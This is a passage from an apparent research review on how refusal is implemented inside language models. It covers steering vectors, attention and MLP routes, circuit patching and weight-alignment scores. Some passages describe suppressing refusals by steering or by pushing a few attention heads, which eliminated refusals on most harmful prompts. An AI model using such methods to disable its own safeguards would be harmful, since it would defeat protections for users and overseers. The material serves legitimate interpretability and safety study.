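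For example, suppose the RMS is 2 at one token and 4 at another, so ρ is 0.5 at the first and 0.25 at the second. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token and 10% on the second has a factor of 0.475. If the weights are swapped, the factor is 0.275. If every token had the same RMS, the factor would be the same wherever the heads attended.

This is why, as with the two hand-worked heads, weight scores work well for the value route when the vector is at every token. The main exception is probably a head that attends mostly to a token with an unusually large RMS, such as the first token in many models. If that token had an RMS of 100 and received 90% of the attention, while the other tokens had an RMS of 2, the factor would fall from 0.5 to about 0.06.

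*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier version of this derivation without the normalisation, so the factor is exactly one. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) applies the same algebra to biases, which are constant vectors learned during training. A bias on the values is added unchanged to the head's output.

In later layers the steering also changes x_j, and the first term of the equation carries those indirect effects.

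### Why the keys mostly drop out

Adding s to every key shifts all the scores for a query by about the same amount, and the softmax cancels a uniform shift. This partly explains why so few top edges entered keys. The remaining change in the attention score comes from the query side and equals q_s·k_j, where q_s is what s adds to the query and k_j is the ordinary key at token j.

The cancellation follows from the equations that Cheng and colleagues give for the steered scores, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove it for vectors added directly to a head's queries, keys and values. They also show how the query vector changes the ratio between the attention weights of two tokens:

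new ratio = old ratio × exp(q_s·(k_j − k_j′) / √d′)

Here d′ is the number of entries in a query. If the exponent is 1, the ratio rises by a factor of about 2.7.

In a real model the cancellation is inexact for two reasons. One is that the normalisation multiplies the added key by ρ_j, which differs between tokens. For example, if s would add 6 to every score before this scaling, it adds 3 at a token where ρ_j is 0.5 and 1.5 at a token where ρ_j is 0.25. That difference of 1.5 multiplies the ratio of their attention weights by about 4.5.

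The other reason is rotary encoding, which makes the shift vary with distance. Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their proof and say that the argument extends to it with minor modifications. The cancellation is exact if one adds the same vector to all keys after the rotation. Residual steering changes the keys before the rotation, so the cancellation is only approximate.

### The query side can still matter

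The remaining term may not be small. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied vectors added only to queries, where they can affect the model only by changing attention. These vectors made answers more truthful on a test of common misconceptions. Removing the parts of the vectors that lay along the main directions in which keys differ eliminated most of the steering effect, even when those directions accounted for only 20% of the variation in the keys.

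Moving attention also harms performance on other tasks. Stronger steering more often drew attention away from the few tokens that a head relied on for reasoning and retrieval tasks. When Luo and colleagues blocked only this kind of shift, they kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the harm by a factor of 5 to 7.

Torop and colleagues compared steering with query vectors and with value vectors on several behaviours, which a language model scored from 1 to 4. In Llama 3.1 8B, query steering raised the score for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to be changed) from 1.94 to 3.29, while value steering raised it to 2.93. But in Gemma 2 9B, query steering raised the power-seeking score only from 1.62 to 1.73, while value steering raised it to 2.57. So the better route depends on the behaviour and the model.

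Query vectors could also be three to eight times as strong as value vectors before the answers deteriorated. A vector added to a layer's attention input steers queries and values at the same strength, and the researchers suggest that the values limit how strong it can be. The paper didn't test refusal, but if the same limit applies there, a refusal vector may have little effect on attention partly because a strength that suits the values is too weak for the queries.

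### When the direction is at only some tokens

The cancellation on the key side depends on adding s at every token. Suppose a head attends equally to ten tokens, so each has a weight of 0.1, and adding s to a token raises its attention score by 3. Adding s to all ten tokens leaves the weights unchanged, but adding it to only one raises that token's weight to 0.69. The head then copies about seven times as much of s from that token as it would have with its original attention.

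Attention may therefore still matter on ordinary harmful prompts, where the refusal direction may be strong at only a few tokens, even if it has little effect under uniform steering.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the model's internal representation of one written state at a single token, without changing the text. On one version of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank.

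In this version, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicted the next state, removed 94% of the effect. In a second version with different rules, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and blocking a set of four connections removed 68.7%. These results show that the edit depended on particular heads attending to a particular token, which isn't necessary when the same vector is present at every position. They don't show that the edit changed where the model attended, because blocking a connection also blocks the values it carries.

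Steering can also change activations by more than ordinary processing does. In two other tasks, Shih and colleagues needed vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations they were trying to imitate. Vectors of the natural length had little effect. The refusal vector is less extreme. At a strength of one, it is as large as the natural difference at one template token, but adding it to all the other tokens in the prompt and answer is still unusual.

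### Blocking one route at a time

Cheng and colleagues tested the routes with four interventions on the difference-in-means vector. They added the vector to induce refusals on 100 harmless prompts and subtracted it to suppress refusals on 100 harmful ones.

To freeze attention, they ran the model twice for each generated token. They first ran it without steering and stored the attention weights of every head. They then ran it with steering, but with the stored weights in place of the new ones, and used this second run to choose the token. To freeze the values, they did the same with the value vectors. Each intervention blocks the total effect of steering on the component it freezes.

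The other two interventions block only direct effects. One removes the steering value vectors by subtracting the normalised steering vector from every head's value input. The other subtracts the steering vector from the inputs to the MLPs.

The table shows how much steering performance drops, in percentage points of prompts. The first number in each pair is for inducing refusals and the second is for suppressing them.

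| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 3 / 6 | 11 / 15 | 5 / 13 | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 57 / 74 | 96 / 60 | 47 / 50 | 64.00 |
| Steering value vectors removed | 35 / 60 | 86 / 38 | 17 / 46 | 47.00 |
| Direct MLP input removed | 29 / 23 | 50 / 76 | 60 / 33 | 45.17 |

The result for attention is the most consistent. Freezing attention lowered the score by at most 15 points in any model, while each of the other interventions lowered it by at least 17 points in every test. Some of the attention losses are small enough to be noise, since one point is a single prompt. Freezing is also a demanding test because it removes every change in attention at every layer, including those the steering causes indirectly. Attention still has to move values between tokens in these runs, but it mostly doesn't need to move them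 differently than it does without steering.

It is less clear whether the values or the MLPs matter more. Freezing the values caused a larger loss than removing the direct MLP input, but freezing blocks a total effect, while removing the MLP input blocks only a direct one. Removing the steering value vectors is a fairer comparison for the MLP result, and the average losses from these two interventions differ by less than two points. When the losses are averaged over the two kinds of steering, the value vectors mattered more in Gemma (a loss of 47.5 points compared with 26), the MLP input mattered more in Qwen (46.5 compared with 31.5), and the two were about equal in Llama.

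Llama's averages are similar, but its results differ greatly between inducing and suppressing refusals. Removing the steering value vectors weakened steering more when inducing refusals, while removing the MLP input weakened it more when suppressing them. Qwen showed the reverse. Testing only one kind of steering could therefore miss components that read the direction and matter for the other.

The losses also aren't shares of a fixed total. For inducing refusals in Llama, the losses for the value vectors and the direct MLP input add up to 136 points, although only 97 points could be lost. The two routes must overlap or depend on each other. For instance, an MLP neuron might respond only when it receives both the steering vector and something a head has written.

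Sinii and colleagues found a similar split between routes for vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. They added one just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and more than half of the gain in accuracy remained when the vector bypassed that layer's attention. Adding the vector to the value input of one head recovered the rest, whereas adding it to any single query or key input did little.

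This test complements the refusal experiments because it adds the vector to one input instead of removing it. But it covers only the last layer, and the result was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where about 70% of the gain bypassed attention and no single head accounted for the rest.

### Weights say less about the MLP route

The argument for the value route doesn't apply to MLPs. Even when s is present at every token, a gated neuron's response to it depends on the neuron's other inputs, as in the two hand-worked examples. Removing the direct MLP input caused an average drop of 45 points, so any search for readers that uses weights alone has a serious gap. Cheng and colleagues leave a closer study of the MLPs to future work.

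### Reading the value vectors as words

The steering value vectors also give some idea of what the heads contribute. Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to them. This method multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix, as if the vector were the final state of the residual stream, and lists the words whose scores the vector raises most. The input-dependent factor is positive, so it doesn't change the order of the words.

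In Gemma, head L16H1 gave similar words for all three steering vectors, such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". In Llama, the list for L15H15 included "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot". The steering vectors themselves were sometimes much harder to interpret. One of Gemma's trained vectors gave mostly unrelated fragments, even though several heads turned it into words about refusal or harm. This suggests that a head's OV circuit can pick out a meaningful part of a vector even when the whole vector is hard to interpret.

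L25H6 in Gemma was less consistent. It gave words about harm for two of the steering vectors, but none of those words were in the top 100 for the third.

L17H6 in Gemma works against the steering. It had a strongly negative attribution score, and the top words for its steering value vector made little sense. When the researchers reversed the vector's sign, words about harm appeared. When steering adds the refusal vector, this head therefore seems to remove some of the content that other heads add. The researchers suggest that this may be a side effect of superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so that expressing a concept in some heads forces others to express its opposite. They didn't test this explanation.

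Ranking heads by the length of the steering value vector would treat L17H6 like any other reader, because reversing a vector doesn't change its length. That would be correct for finding heads that respond to the refusal vector, but misleading for finding heads that help produce a refusal.

The word lists are weaker evidence than they may look. The researchers picked the words in their main figures by hand from each head's top 20, and the full lists are noisier. For example, the list for L12H9 in Llama starts with "reading" and "Reading" and includes "partners" alongside "alarming" and "warning". The paper doesn't compare these lists with those of heads that had low attribution scores, so we don't know how often an unimportant head would give similar words.

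The researchers first chose heads by attribution, which requires running the model, and then interpreted them from the weights. They didn't test whether a ranking by weights alone would have found the same heads. They could rank heads by the length of their steering value vectors and compare the result with the attribution scores for the direct edges into the heads' values. The derivation gives good reason to expect agreement about how much of the vector each head copies, but much less reason to expect agreement about the effect on refusal, which also depends on what later components do with the output.

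### A model that steering controls through attention

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) describe a case where the attention route dominates. They studied looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. One was Ouro-2.6B, a language model they trained to track a letter passed among ten people. Each prompt contained ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" in random order, then asked who had the letter after a certain number of steps.

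They first trained the model on questions with one to four steps, then froze its weights and trained a steering map that changed the stream at every token before the second, third and fourth loops. On eight-step questions, the model got 0 of 256 right without steering and 251 with it.

One experiment tested the route by inserting the attention patterns of sixteen heads from the fourth loop of the steered run into the unsteered run, which kept its own values. This alone gave 248 correct answers. Inserting the steered values instead gave none, as did inserting patterns from an unrelated prompt, from the wrong loop or from sixteen other heads.

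They also did the reverse and put unsteered patterns into the steered run, similar to how Cheng and colleagues froze attention. This caused an average drop of 8.83 points in the refusal experiments. Here, it reduced the number of correct answers from 251 to 0.

The type of steering explains part of the difference. Wu and colleagues' map multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix and then adds a constant, instead of only adding one constant vector. It can therefore change the keys by different amounts at different tokens, and the softmax doesn't cancel such changes. The task probably matters too, because the required name is already in the prompt and the heads only have to find the right sentence. Refusal steering has to make the model refuse a request that it would otherwise answer, and a change in attention may not be enough.

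The sixteen heads act late, after the steering has affected two earlier loops. By then the model may have identified the sentence that contains the answer, and the heads' attention patterns may simply point to it. The experiment shows that these patterns carry the result of the steering, but the steering may have produced them through other routes.

The effect was also weaker in three small models that Wu and colleagues trained to follow paths through a graph. Inserting steered patterns raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% under full steering. The reverse swap lowered accuracy only to 68.1%, so much of the steering effect in these models didn't depend on the replaced patterns.

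## Refusal on ordinary prompts: which components pass the signal on

On an ordinary prompt, the model has to detect a harmful request from the text alone, without an added refusal vector. The components that produce the refusal may therefore differ from those that respond to an added vector.

### From a circuit to a direction

Some of the researchers who later found the single refusal direction first looked for a refusal circuit in Llama-2 7B Chat. They wrote 16 requests to make something harmful and 16 to make something harmless, such as a pie, all identically worded except for the item. They inserted activations from harmful runs into harmless ones and measured the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure".

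One strong signal appeared at a chat-template token after the request. Six heads in layers 5 to 10 contributed most to it. Inserting just their outputs was roughly enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, and doubling those outputs made the refusals clearer. But reducing the same heads' outputs on harmful requests didn't stop the model from refusing. Redundancy would explain this, as in the earlier example of two heads that supply the same signal.

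Arditi and colleagues then used activation patching, path patching and attribution patching, but found only the rough outline of a circuit and learned little from it before turning to directions. The eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that write most of the refusal direction write less of it when other text in the prompt draws their attention away from the request. Because the weights don't change, a score computed from them alone would be the same in both cases, as with the two hand-worked heads.

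### Measuring recognition and refusal separately

Weng and colleagues studied whole attention layers and MLPs instead of single heads. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions. Base models are trained only to predict text, and post-training teaches them to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

They measured recognition with the classifiers from the background section. For refusal, they applied the logit lens to the residual stream partway through the network and computed

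E = log Σ_refusal exp(z_r) − log Σ_compliance exp(z_c)

The z's are logits. The first sum runs over words typical of refusals and the second over words typical of compliant answers, so E is the log odds of the first group against the second. A component's writing score is the change in E when it adds its output. A score of 3 means that the component multiplies the odds of a refusal word by about 20.

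Suppose an MLP raises E by 3 on harmful prompts and by 0.5 on harmless ones. The difference, 2.5, is its harm-selective writing. An MLP that made refusal words more likely by the same amount on every prompt would score zero.

Post-training affected writing much more clearly than recognition. The classifiers didn't systematically improve for either kind of component, so the base models already contained usable information about harm. But the MLPs' harm-selective writing, summed over layers, rose in all 18 pairs, compared with 12 pairs for attention. The MLPs also cancelled less of one another's writing. For each unit of harm-selective writing towards refusal, they wrote 0.78 units against refusal in the base models and 0.32 in the instruction-tuned models.

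The writing also seemed to move to later layers. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive writing before post-training and 64% afterwards. However, the instruction-tuned models received their prompts in a chat template and the base models didn't, so Weng and colleagues gave both versions of six models identical plain text and measured at the same token. MLP writing was still stronger after post-training in all six, but the last quarter's share rose in only two. So post-training reliably strengthens the writing, but its concentration in late layers may depend on the chat format.

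The measure also favours late layers. An early MLP could write a signal that a later layer turns into "sorry" and still score close to zero, because the output matrix doesn't translate that signal into a word. The choice of words matters less. With four word lists in three instruction-tuned models, MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of 12 cases.

In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering, classifiers could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs wrote little towards refusal until the last position before the visible answer, where the median score, summed over layers, rose to 16.8. Researchers who test for readers only in the middle of the reasoning could therefore miss the components that produce the refusal.

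### Cutting the path from attention to MLPs

A writing score doesn't show what a component responds to. Weng and colleagues tested this with the path-cutting experiment whose Gemma result appeared in the background section. The full procedure was:

1. Choose a set of attention layers and a set of MLPs downstream of them, and fix both sets before the test.
2. Run the model on both prompts and store the outputs of these components at the position just before the answer.
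3. Run the benign prompt again, but give the chosen attention layers their outputs from the harmful run. Let everything else recompute. The change in the final value of E is the total effect, T.
4. Repeat step 3 while holding the chosen MLPs at their outputs from the original benign run. The part of T that disappears is the blocked effect, B.
5. Swap the roles of the two prompts and repeat.

Holding the chosen MLPs' outputs at their original values would change nothing if none of those MLPs responded to the inserted attention outputs. If doing so clearly blocks some of the effect, at least some of the MLPs read what attention supplied or something other components computed from it.

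The table gives B as a share of T in three models without a reasoning phase. The last column is a control in which the researchers held one random set of the same number of later MLPs.

| Model | Attention outputs inserted | Blocked by chosen MLPs | Blocked by random later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful into benign | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmful into benign | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | Benign into harmful | 69% | 30% |
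| Gemma4 12B | Harmful into benign | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma4 12B | Benign into harmful | 87% | 84% |

The table omits benign-into-harmful insertion in Llama because it had no clear effect to block. In Qwen3.5 9B, the chosen MLPs blocked only 19% and 11% of the effect.

The chosen MLPs did better than the random ones in every row, but the gap is small in Gemma. Each model had just one random set, so we don't know how much results would vary between random sets. Only Qwen3 8B gives strong evidence that the choice of MLPs matters much.

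Another control is more convincing because it compares MLPs and attention in exactly the same layers. The researchers chose these later layers using half of the prompt pairs, then tested on the other half, holding either the MLP or the attention outputs at their original values. Holding the MLPs blocked 27% of the effect in Llama, 79% in Qwen3 and 83% in Gemma. Holding attention blocked 19% in Gemma but increased the effect by 15% in Llama and 35% in Qwen3. Llama's MLP share is lower than in the table, perhaps because this test held two MLPs instead of five and pooled both directions of insertion.

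The generated answers often changed in the same way. In Qwen3 8B, refusals of the 100 benign requests rose from 11 to 39 after the insertion and fell back to 14 when the MLPs were kept at their original values, similar to the Gemma result in the background section. When models reasoned first, the insertion barely changed their answers, probably because the written reasoning had already determined the answer.

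Even in models where MLPs clearly read attention outputs, the experiment doesn't identify which direction they read. The inserted outputs include every difference in what attention gathered from the two prompts, such as topic and wording, so an MLP may respond to differences unrelated to the refusal direction r.

To separate these possibilities, we could rerun the test inserting only the part of the attention outputs that lies along r, then only the remainder, and compare how much of each effect passes through the MLPs. If most of the effect passing through the MLPs came from the remainder, a weight score for r would be a poor guide to their role, even if it accurately measured their sensitivity to r.

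When Weng and colleagues swapped the output of one attention layer at a time, the final score changed but the MLP in the same layer responded little. So the signal doesn't simply pass from each attention layer to the MLP next to it. The response is probably spread across several later MLPs.

### The training method changes which components matter

Different post-training methods can leave the same base model with different refusal circuits. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, a second version that added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

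The researchers ran each model on harmful prompts and replaced activations with those from harmless prompts. They first replaced the whole residual stream at each layer and kept the five layers with the largest effects. Within these layers, they used gradients to estimate each component's effect, then measured the effects of the MLPs and the five highest-ranked heads exactly by patching them.

An effect of 1 means that replacing a component's output moves the refusal score all the way to its value on the harmless prompt. A negative effect means that the replacement strengthens refusal, so the component normally weakens it. The table shows the main results.

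| Model | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | L30H25: −0.33 | MLP 31: +0.90 | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | All tested components: +0.24 to +0.47 | MLP 39: −0.44; MLP 37: +0.25 | All tested components: +0.24 to +0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | Late MLPs support refusal | MLP 31: −0.36 | MLP 32: +0.48 |

A list of important components from one chat model may therefore not apply to another, even if both started from the same base weights. Each training method also moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the version with reasoning ended up furthest from the other two. Weight scores would have to use each model's own direction as well as its own weights.

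The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO used a different training set, with 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. Some rankings are also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rank correlation was 0.93 for Gemma trained with reasoning, but 0.45 for ordinary supervised training and 0.39 for ORPO. Gemma's components had similar effects under those last two methods, so small changes in the data could easily reorder them.

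Exact patching also showed that the gradient estimates gave many components an effect with the wrong sign, particularly in models trained with reasoning. Such an error would make a component that supports refusal appear to oppose it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these errors partly to indirect effects that the estimates miss. Nonlinear behaviour, which they also mention, is a more likely cause, because a gradient of the final score already includes the response of later components.

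The method of choosing layers may also have missed some components that read the direction. Near the end of the network, the residual stream at the last token almost determines the next word, so replacing it there will change the answer no matter where in the network the decision took place. Restricting the search to the layers with the largest effects therefore favours components that finish a refusal over those that first respond to the signal.

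Steering results fit this concern. In Gemma trained with reasoning, adding the refusal direction at layers 22–26, where it was largest relative to the stream, reduced harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the five layers with the largest patching effects, between 27 and 40, reduced them by 5.8 points. A simple explanation is that more components can read a direction when it is added earlier.

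### What a component's output can tell us

The two kinds of component seem to swap roles when we change what we measure. MLPs contribute most to refusal words, but attention contributes most to the refusal direction. Siu and colleagues showed the latter by taking the components that had mattered in their interventions and computing

α_c = (r_c · r) / ‖r‖²

Here r_c is the difference between component c's mean output on harmful and harmless prompts, and r is the refusal direction at the intervention layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, the α_c values for everything upstream add to 1. The selected components accounted for 0.50 to 0.63 of that total, and attention layers made the largest individual contributions in all four models.

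These results are compatible with those of Weng and colleagues. Attention could write most of the direction by the middle of the network, and later MLPs could read it and produce the words. This account of refusal is plausible, but it combines findings about different targets, and neither study traces r itself from the attention layers into the late MLPs.

Projection can also be misleading about which components write the refusal direction. In Qwen3 4B, the MLPs in layers 12 and 14 had negative values of α_c, so on average they wrote against the direction. Yet leaving either MLP out of the intervention reduced the intervention's effect on refusals by around ten percentage points. This may be because α_c compares two averages. If an MLP writes 3 units of r on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones, the difference is −1, but removing r from its output still takes away 3 units on a harmful prompt.

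Another problem is that Son and colleagues used the projection onto their late direction for unanswerable questions both to select heads and to judge the effect of removing them. Removing the ten heads that contributed most to this direction reduced the projection much more than removing random heads did. This confirms that the heads write the direction, but it doesn't show that they change whether the model refuses.

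Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, projected the refusal direction backwards through the weights. For each head, they calculated

r_in = W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ r

r_in is the input direction that would make the head write r. Summing r_in over all heads in a layer gives the target direction for the previous layer, and the method repeats this step back to the first layer. The researchers then measured how strongly each head's output matched its own projected direction and used these activations to classify the heads.

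The formula resembles the value-side score W_O W_V r, but it measures whether a head writes r rather than whether it reads r. If a head reads only direction v and writes only direction u, then W_O W_V = u vᵀ, so its value-side score depends on v·r and its backward projection depends on u·r. For example, a head that reads the refusal direction r and writes a perpendicular direction for "sorry" has a high value-side score but a backward projection of zero. The method can therefore find heads that contribute to r, along with what they would have to read to do so, but it can miss heads that read r.

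It also leaves out the MLPs and the normalisation. At each step it replaces r entirely with the heads' projections, although anything an early head writes along r can also stay in the stream unchanged.

Yin and colleagues tested their classification by pushing the outputs of one class of heads against the heads' projected directions. In Llama-3 8B, changing 21 classified heads eliminated refusals on 99.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 4.0% for 21 random heads. In Llama-2 7B, the figures were 84% for 20 classified heads and 10% for random ones. This is strong evidence that the classified heads' outputs affect refusal. But the size of the push depends on the length of each head's projected direction, so the random heads may not have received an equally strong intervention.

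### Are harmfulness and refusal separate directions?

If a model represents "this request is harmful" separately from "I will refuse", a component could read one and ignore the other. The usual way of finding the refusal direction can't distinguish them. Write a simplified activation as

x = b + H h + R q

where h is a harm direction, q is a refusal direction, and b is everything else. H is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if the model will refuse and 0 if it won't. When the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, H and R are always equal, so the difference in means is

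r = h + q

Now suppose h and q are perpendicular and have length one. A neuron with a weight of 2 on h and a neuron with a weight of 2 on q both have a dot product of 2 with r. A neuron with weights of 1 on h and −1 on q has a dot product of zero, even though it reads both. The score for r would therefore not distinguish the harm reader from the refusal reader, and it would miss the neuron that compares the two.

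There is some evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Nguyen and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate representations of the two, and Jinman Wu and colleagues (2026), who split refusal into recognition and execution. The results of Weng and colleagues point the same way. Information about harm is present before post-training, when the MLPs write much less of the refusal signal, and stays readable during reasoning, when they again write little of it. But a classifier can succeed by using topics and wording common in harmful requests, so its success doesn't prove that the model has a single harm direction.

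In finished chat models, the two signals often rise together. Among harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, those that models wrongly refused had stronger harm signals and usually more refusal writing than those they answered. The wrongly refused requests still had weaker harm signals than clearly harmful requests.

Refusals of unanswerable questions, or knowledge refusals, offer another comparison because these questions needn't be harmful. Son and colleagues trained a classifier on safety refusals and their answered counterparts, and it was right 80–86% of the time on knowledge refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58–63% of the time on safety refusals. The first result suggests that the safety direction contains something about refusing in general. However, the two sets of questions covered the same topics, including searches for people's phone numbers,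 so some unanswerable questions may have looked harmful too.

The evidence for separate readers is weaker. The late MLPs in the path-cutting test might read h and compute the decision to refuse, or they might read q and convert an earlier decision into output tokens. Either case would produce a large blocked effect.

To tell these apart, researchers would need prompts on which harm and refusal don't coincide. In the simplified formula, comparing harmful and harmless prompts that the model refuses would isolate h, and comparing refused and answered prompts that are all harmless would isolate q. Subtracting h and q separately from an MLP's input on ordinary harmful prompts would then test which one the MLP reads. An MLP that responds to h and writes q would be especially interesting because it would help turn recognition of harm into refusal.

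## True-or-false judgements: weight alignment against measured response

Ahmad and colleagues compared weight scores with measured responses for individual neurons, which none of the refusal experiments did. They studied a simpler decision than refusal, in which a model reads a factual statement and answers "True" or "False". They used the weights to score how well each of 81 small components lines up with the signal behind the answer, then changed that signal and measured how each component responded.

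### The task and its core neurons

The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. For example, one statement placed a landmark in the right city and the other placed it in the wrong one. The researchers tested instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit for the correct answer's tokens minus the average for the wrong answer's tokens.

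In Llama, only one MLP neuron had a large effect on the margin, and in each of the other models two did. The researchers call these neurons the core. When they replaced the core's activations with those from the other statement in the pair, the total margin fell by 53–57%.

The swap reverses the core's signal, so if the margin were linear and the core carried everything, the margin would fall by 200%. By that standard, the core carries a little more than a quarter of the signal, rather than over half.

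### Reducing and reversing the signal

To change the signal gradually, the researchers set each core neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

Here a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner statement, and λ is the dose. Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, λ = 1 leaves the activation at 5, λ = 0 removes the signal by setting it to the midpoint of 3, and λ = −1 fully reverses the signal by setting it to 1.

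Ordinary ablations also have a dose on this scale, though researchers don't usually calculate it. In this example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which is more than a full reversal, and +1.5 on the false statement, which makes the signal stronger than normal.

### Measuring a later component at each dose

The later components were mostly single MLP neurons, plus single output channels and singular directions from attention heads. To measure one such unit at dose λ:

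1. Run the true statement with the core at dose λ and record the margin.
2. Run the false statement with its core also at dose λ, and record the unit's activation.
3. Run the true statement again with the core at dose λ, but give the unit the activation from step 2.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1. The result is E(λ), the unit's contribution to the correct answer.
5. Repeat with the two statements' roles swapped.

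At λ = 1 this is ordinary activation patching. At λ = 0 the core has the same value on both statements, so the unit's activation can differ between them only through information that bypasses the core.

Ahmad and colleagues found that most contributions roughly follow a straight line between λ = −1 and λ = 1:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, *own*, is what the unit contributes without the core's signal. The slope γ measures how much the contribution depends on that signal. The table shows the fitted lines for two neurons in the same layer of Qwen.

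| Neuron | own | γ | E at λ = 1 | E at λ = 0 | E at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L27.n15192 | 0.149 | 0.049 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| L27.n4228 | −0.356 | −0.409 | −0.765 | −0.356 | 0.053 |

The first neuron has a positive slope. It normally adds about 0.2 logits to the correct answer's margin and adds less as the core's signal weakens and reverses. The researchers call such a unit a relay because it passes the signal on.

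The second neuron also depends on the core, but its slope is negative, so it normally lowers the margin by about 0.77. This reduction is about half as large when the core's signal is absent, and it disappears when the signal is reversed.

### How well the line fits

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13 units, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the models as a whole, because the researchers chose only units whose output weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong".

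The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, with separate intercepts for true and false statements, then tested it at ½ and −½. The median error was within 9% of a unit's response range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variance, depending on the model.

These new doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve might have predicted them well. Joining the nearest measured points gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, measured relative to the noise, so the true responses bend slightly. Most responses level off beyond λ = −1. The straight line is a useful approximation within the normal range of activations.

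### Comparing the slopes with the weights

The weight score z, introduced with the hand-worked examples, is the number of standard deviations by which a unit's cosine exceeds the average for random readers in its layer. Here the direction is the core's output vector.

The rank correlation between z and the size of γ was 0.55 in Llama, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.82 in both Gemma and Qwen. In each model, a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that weights can help rank the units that depend on a signal, at least within a list of plausible candidates.

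Because z has no sign, a component that passes the signal on and one that counteracts it can get the same score. z also predicts the ranking of the slopes but not their size.

Weight alignment can also miss readers. Neuron L21.n4049 had the third-largest slope in Llama, but its z was only 0.5. The six attention-head units among Llama's 18 reliable units all had z scores between −1.2 and 0.0. The score for heads used only their value weights. These units may have responded through their queries or keys, or through other components between them and the core, since the measured slope covers the total effect.

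A high score also doesn't prove that a unit reads the direction. In Qwen, neuron L22.n4538 had a z of 14.1, higher than all but two of the later units with reliable slopes. But it is in the same layer as one core neuron and an earlier layer than the other, so it can't read either of them. Its score may be high because neurons that deal with similar content can have similar weights.

It is also hard to tell whether z tracks a unit's dependence on the core or its general importance for the answer. The rank correlation between z and the size of each unit's effect in the unaltered model was 0.68–0.86, about as strong as the correlation between z and γ. That effect equals own + γ, so it is related to γ by definition. Leaving the unaltered run out of the fit gave correlations of 0.43–0.83 between z and the slope. This helps distinguish the two possibilities, but Ahmad and colleagues don't claim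 that the weights encode the slope on its own.

The slope, like an edge attribution score, also depends on how much the unit's output affects the answer, so a neuron could respond strongly to the core and still have a slope near zero. A more direct test of reading would compare z with the change in the unit's own activation.

The selection of units is probably the largest limitation for someone searching a whole model. A scan of Qwen marked 6,310 units whose output weights relate to truth or falsity, but the correlation for Qwen was calculated from only 16 units. The experiment doesn't show how many other units have high scores but don't respond to the core, or how many respond to the core but write nothing recognisable.

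### Ten heads in GPT-2

The researchers repeated the experiment on the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Other people had already chosen this circuit's components. The core was two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and the candidates were the circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11. Each of the 300 pairs was a sentence and a copy with the two names swapped.

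Seven of the ten heads followed the line, all with negative slopes. L10H7, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope at −0.89, seven times the next steepest.

Each head got three weight scores, based on how well the name movers' output lines up with the head's query, key and value weights. The scores' rank correlations with the size of the slope were 0.82 for queries, −0.25 for keys and −0.26 for values. Allowing for the fact that three scores were tested, a query correlation this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The strong query correlation makes sense because the name movers, like the S-inhibition heads, write at the last token, where later heads form their queries.

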